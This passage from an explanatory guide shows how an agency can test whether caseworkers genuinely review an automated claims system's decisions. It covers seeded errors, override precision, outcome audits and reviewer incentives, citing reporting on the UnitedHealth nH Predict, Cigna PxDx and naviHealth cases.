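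The seeds should contain the same mix of errors as the system's real mistakes. If six in ten real mistakes come from a wrong or missing fact, six in ten seeds should have that kind of error. The agency should place the seeds at random among live files and make sure the software stops their results from reaching any claimant. It should never plant an error in a live claim.

It also needs to add decisions it knows are right, because a reviewer could catch every seeded error by rejecting everything. As the table shows, the caseworker would reject 35 of 50 wrong decisions and 15 of 50 right ones, while the person who picks files at random would reject 17 of each.

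She caught 35 of the 50 seeded errors, a rate of 70% with a 95% interval of roughly 56–81%. She also rejected 30% of the right decisions, with an interval of about 19–44%. The intervals don't overlap, so she can tell some wrong decisions from right ones. The agency would need 200 seeded errors to narrow the interval for her catch rate to about 63–76%.

A good score on seeded errors doesn't make her overrides worthwhile. Write h for the share of wrong decisions she rejects, f for the share of right ones she rejects and e for the system's error rate. Her override precision on live claims is then

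he/(he + f(1 − e)).

With h at 70%, f at 30% and e at 10%, this gives a precision of 21%. If the vendor improves the system until it gets only 1% of claims wrong, her precision falls to about 2%, although she is as good at spotting errors as before. Her overrides would then do more good than harm only if leaving a wrong decision in place were more than 42 times as bad as overturning a right one. The agency should repeat this calculation whenever the system changes.

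### The objection that seeds aren't like real errors

Reviewers may catch planted errors and still miss real ones, because the agency can only plant kinds of error it already knows about. A reviewer who has learned to look for last year's income limit may not notice a new kind of mistake.

Seeds also make errors more common, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Suppose the system gets 1% of claims wrong and the agency adds seeds to another 2% of the queue. Reviewers then meet three times as many errors and will probably be more alert. If the agency runs the test for one week a year, the score will overstate how well they perform in the other 51. If it plants seeds at a steady rate all year, the extra alertness is a real benefit and the score reflects their normal work.

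Testing with seeded errors can also understate a reviewer's value. The errors are planted in closed files, so the caseworker can't call the claimant, and the test misses what they would have learned from the call. A reviewer who mainly contributes information the system doesn't have may do badly on the test and still be worth having.

Because of these problems, passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A caseworker who approves most of the files that list someone else's income as the claimant's is unlikely to catch subtler mistakes. If she does catch the planted errors, the agency still has to find out whether she catches the errors the system itself makes.

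The agency should tell staff that the queue contains seeds, but not which files they are, and it shouldn't discipline anyone for missing one. People who fear the test will reject anything that looks odd, which raises their catch rate and harms claimants.

### Outcome audits

Finding real errors requires investigating real claims, including those where the reviewer accepted the system's decision. Appeals can't replace this. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against denials linked to nH Predict, and many people have repeated this as a 90% error rate. As HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains, the figure covers only challenged denials, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals,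 and we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

More appeals would narrow the range of possible error rates, but not by much. According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee that questioned Cigna noted that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that replace the government's Medicare insurance) appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded. These weren't PxDx denials. If a successful appeal means that the refusal was wrong, between 16% and 96% of the refusals were wrong. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would make the range even wider.

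A random sample avoids this. In the running example, the caseworker agrees with the system on 66 claims, and both are wrong on 3 of them, or 4.5%. If the agency investigates 400 such claims, it should find about 18 errors, which gives an interval of roughly 3–7% for the error rate. It should also investigate about 250 of her rejections, which is enough to estimate her precision at between about 16% and 26%.

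Together, the two samples show what share of the system's real errors she catches. Per hundred claims, she rejects about 7 errors and accepts about 3, so she catches about 70%. If she caught 40% of real errors but 70% of seeded ones, the seeded errors would be too easy, and the agency should replace them with errors from the audit.

The investigators should be independent of the people who made or confirmed the decision. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test, which had found that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although they could hardly have shown one without a test. An outside doctor overturned the refusal seven months after the test. An audit that relies on colleagues to reread the files could repeat that mistake hundreds of times.

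### What happens after a rejection

The agency should also follow each rejection through to the payment. According to Ross and Herman, three former naviHealth case managers said the company turned down most of their requests to extend patients' stays. When staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor told them the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its physicians to read every document. A log of only the case managers' recommendations would have shown people disagreeing freely with the algorithm.

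A supervisor who undoes most of a reviewer's rejections may be doing a good job. Suppose 27 of the caseworker's 34 rejections are mistaken, and her supervisor undid 24 of the 34. If the audit shows that 22 of those 24 were mistaken and only 2 were sound, he is doing an excellent job. If 19 were mistaken and 5 were sound, he is undoing about 70% of both her mistaken and her sound rejections, which is no better than choosing at random.

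Whether the override is a real check also depends on what happens to reviewers who catch errors. Day told Rucker and Armstrong that her bosses didn't want to hear about the errors she was catching. They put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. Nurses, not an AI, had prepared the files she reviewed, but a caseworker reviewing an AI's decisions under the same pressure would soon learn not to look for errors.

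A target can penalize reviewers for rejecting the algorithm's predictions even if it isn't written in terms of rejections. One naviHealth case manager had 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days and a 1% allowance would be less than 5 days. Ross and Herman describe a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the predicted discharge. One such extension would be more than three times the allowance for all 27 patients, so other patients would have to leave early to offset it. Some did leave early, and the 2023 target counted those who went back to hospital or chose to recover at home, which would improve the case manager's figures without helping the next patient who needed more time.

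The Minnesota court considered staff evaluations and discipline relevant to whether people or software made the decisions. An agency should examine its own records to see how a justified rejection affects a caseworker's score on each target. It can also compare the performance ratings of reviewers who reject many decisions and those who reject few. With ten reviewers, that comparison can't prove much, so it's also worth asking departing staff whether rejecting decisions affected their ratings.

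### A test plan

The sample sizes below are for an office where ten caseworkers review 40,000 claims a year. The thresholds are partly a matter of judgement, and the agency should write down its own before it sees any results.

| Measure | Sample | How often | Threshold and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Every file | Monthly | If it halves or doubles while the system and the claims stay the same, find out why. Take no action on the rate alone |
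| Review time | Every file | Monthly | If more than 5% of files fall below the floor, cut the workload. Don't count those files as reviewed |
| Seeded errors, each reviewer | 50 wrong and 50 right decisions | Spread over the year | If she rejects wrong decisions less than 20 percentage points more often than right ones, retrain her |
| Seeded errors, whole office | 125 wrong and 125 right decisions | Quarterly, and after each system update | If the gap is under 12 points, repeat the test at once. After a second failure, withdraw the claim of human review |
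| Outcome audit | 250 rejections and 400 acceptances | Yearly | If precision is clearly below 1/(1 + r), change the procedure |
| Rejections that take effect | Every rejection, with audit results where available | Quarterly | If managers undo sound rejections as often as mistaken ones, change who confirms them. If almost none take effect, withdraw the claim of human review |
| Penalties | Every target and performance rating | Yearly, and when targets change | If a justified rejection lowers a score, change the target |

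The 20-point threshold separates careful reviewers from careless ones fairly well. A caseworker who in the long run rejects 70% of wrong decisions and 30% of right ones would fall below it by chance about one time in sixty. Someone who rejects a third of all files at random would reach it about as rarely. With fewer test files, more careful reviewers would fail and more careless ones would pass.

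Reviewing the seeded cases and known right decisions would take each caseworker less than seven hours a year. The audit would take much more time. If a full investigation takes two hours, 650 of them would take 1,300 hours, or most of a full-time job for a year. Averaged over the 40,000 claims, that is about two minutes each, half as long as the review itself. A small council could share an audit with others that use the same system, but it would still have to run its own seeded tests because its staff and workload differ from theirs.

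If r differs between refusals and approvals, the agency needs a separate sample for each. When r is 1, a precision interval of 16–26% is clearly too low. When r is 5, the break-even point of 17% lies inside that interval, so the agency would need a larger sample before changing anything.

A caseworker who reads every file is reviewing decisions, even if most of her overrides are wrong. The agency can still claim human review, but it has reason to change the procedure, perhaps by limiting her to objections about missing facts or having the system reconsider the claims she rejects. An office that can't tell planted errors from correct decisions isn't reviewing them, even if its accuracy is high because it accepts whatever the system decides.

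Withdrawing the claim of human review means telling claimants and the regulator that the decisions are automated, and meeting the legal conditions for automated decisions. The agency wouldn't lose much legally by admitting this, since token reviewers didn't protect Uber in the Amsterdam case. It should also offer a proper review to everyone who was told that a person had checked their refusal, starting with the files that got less than the minimum review time.
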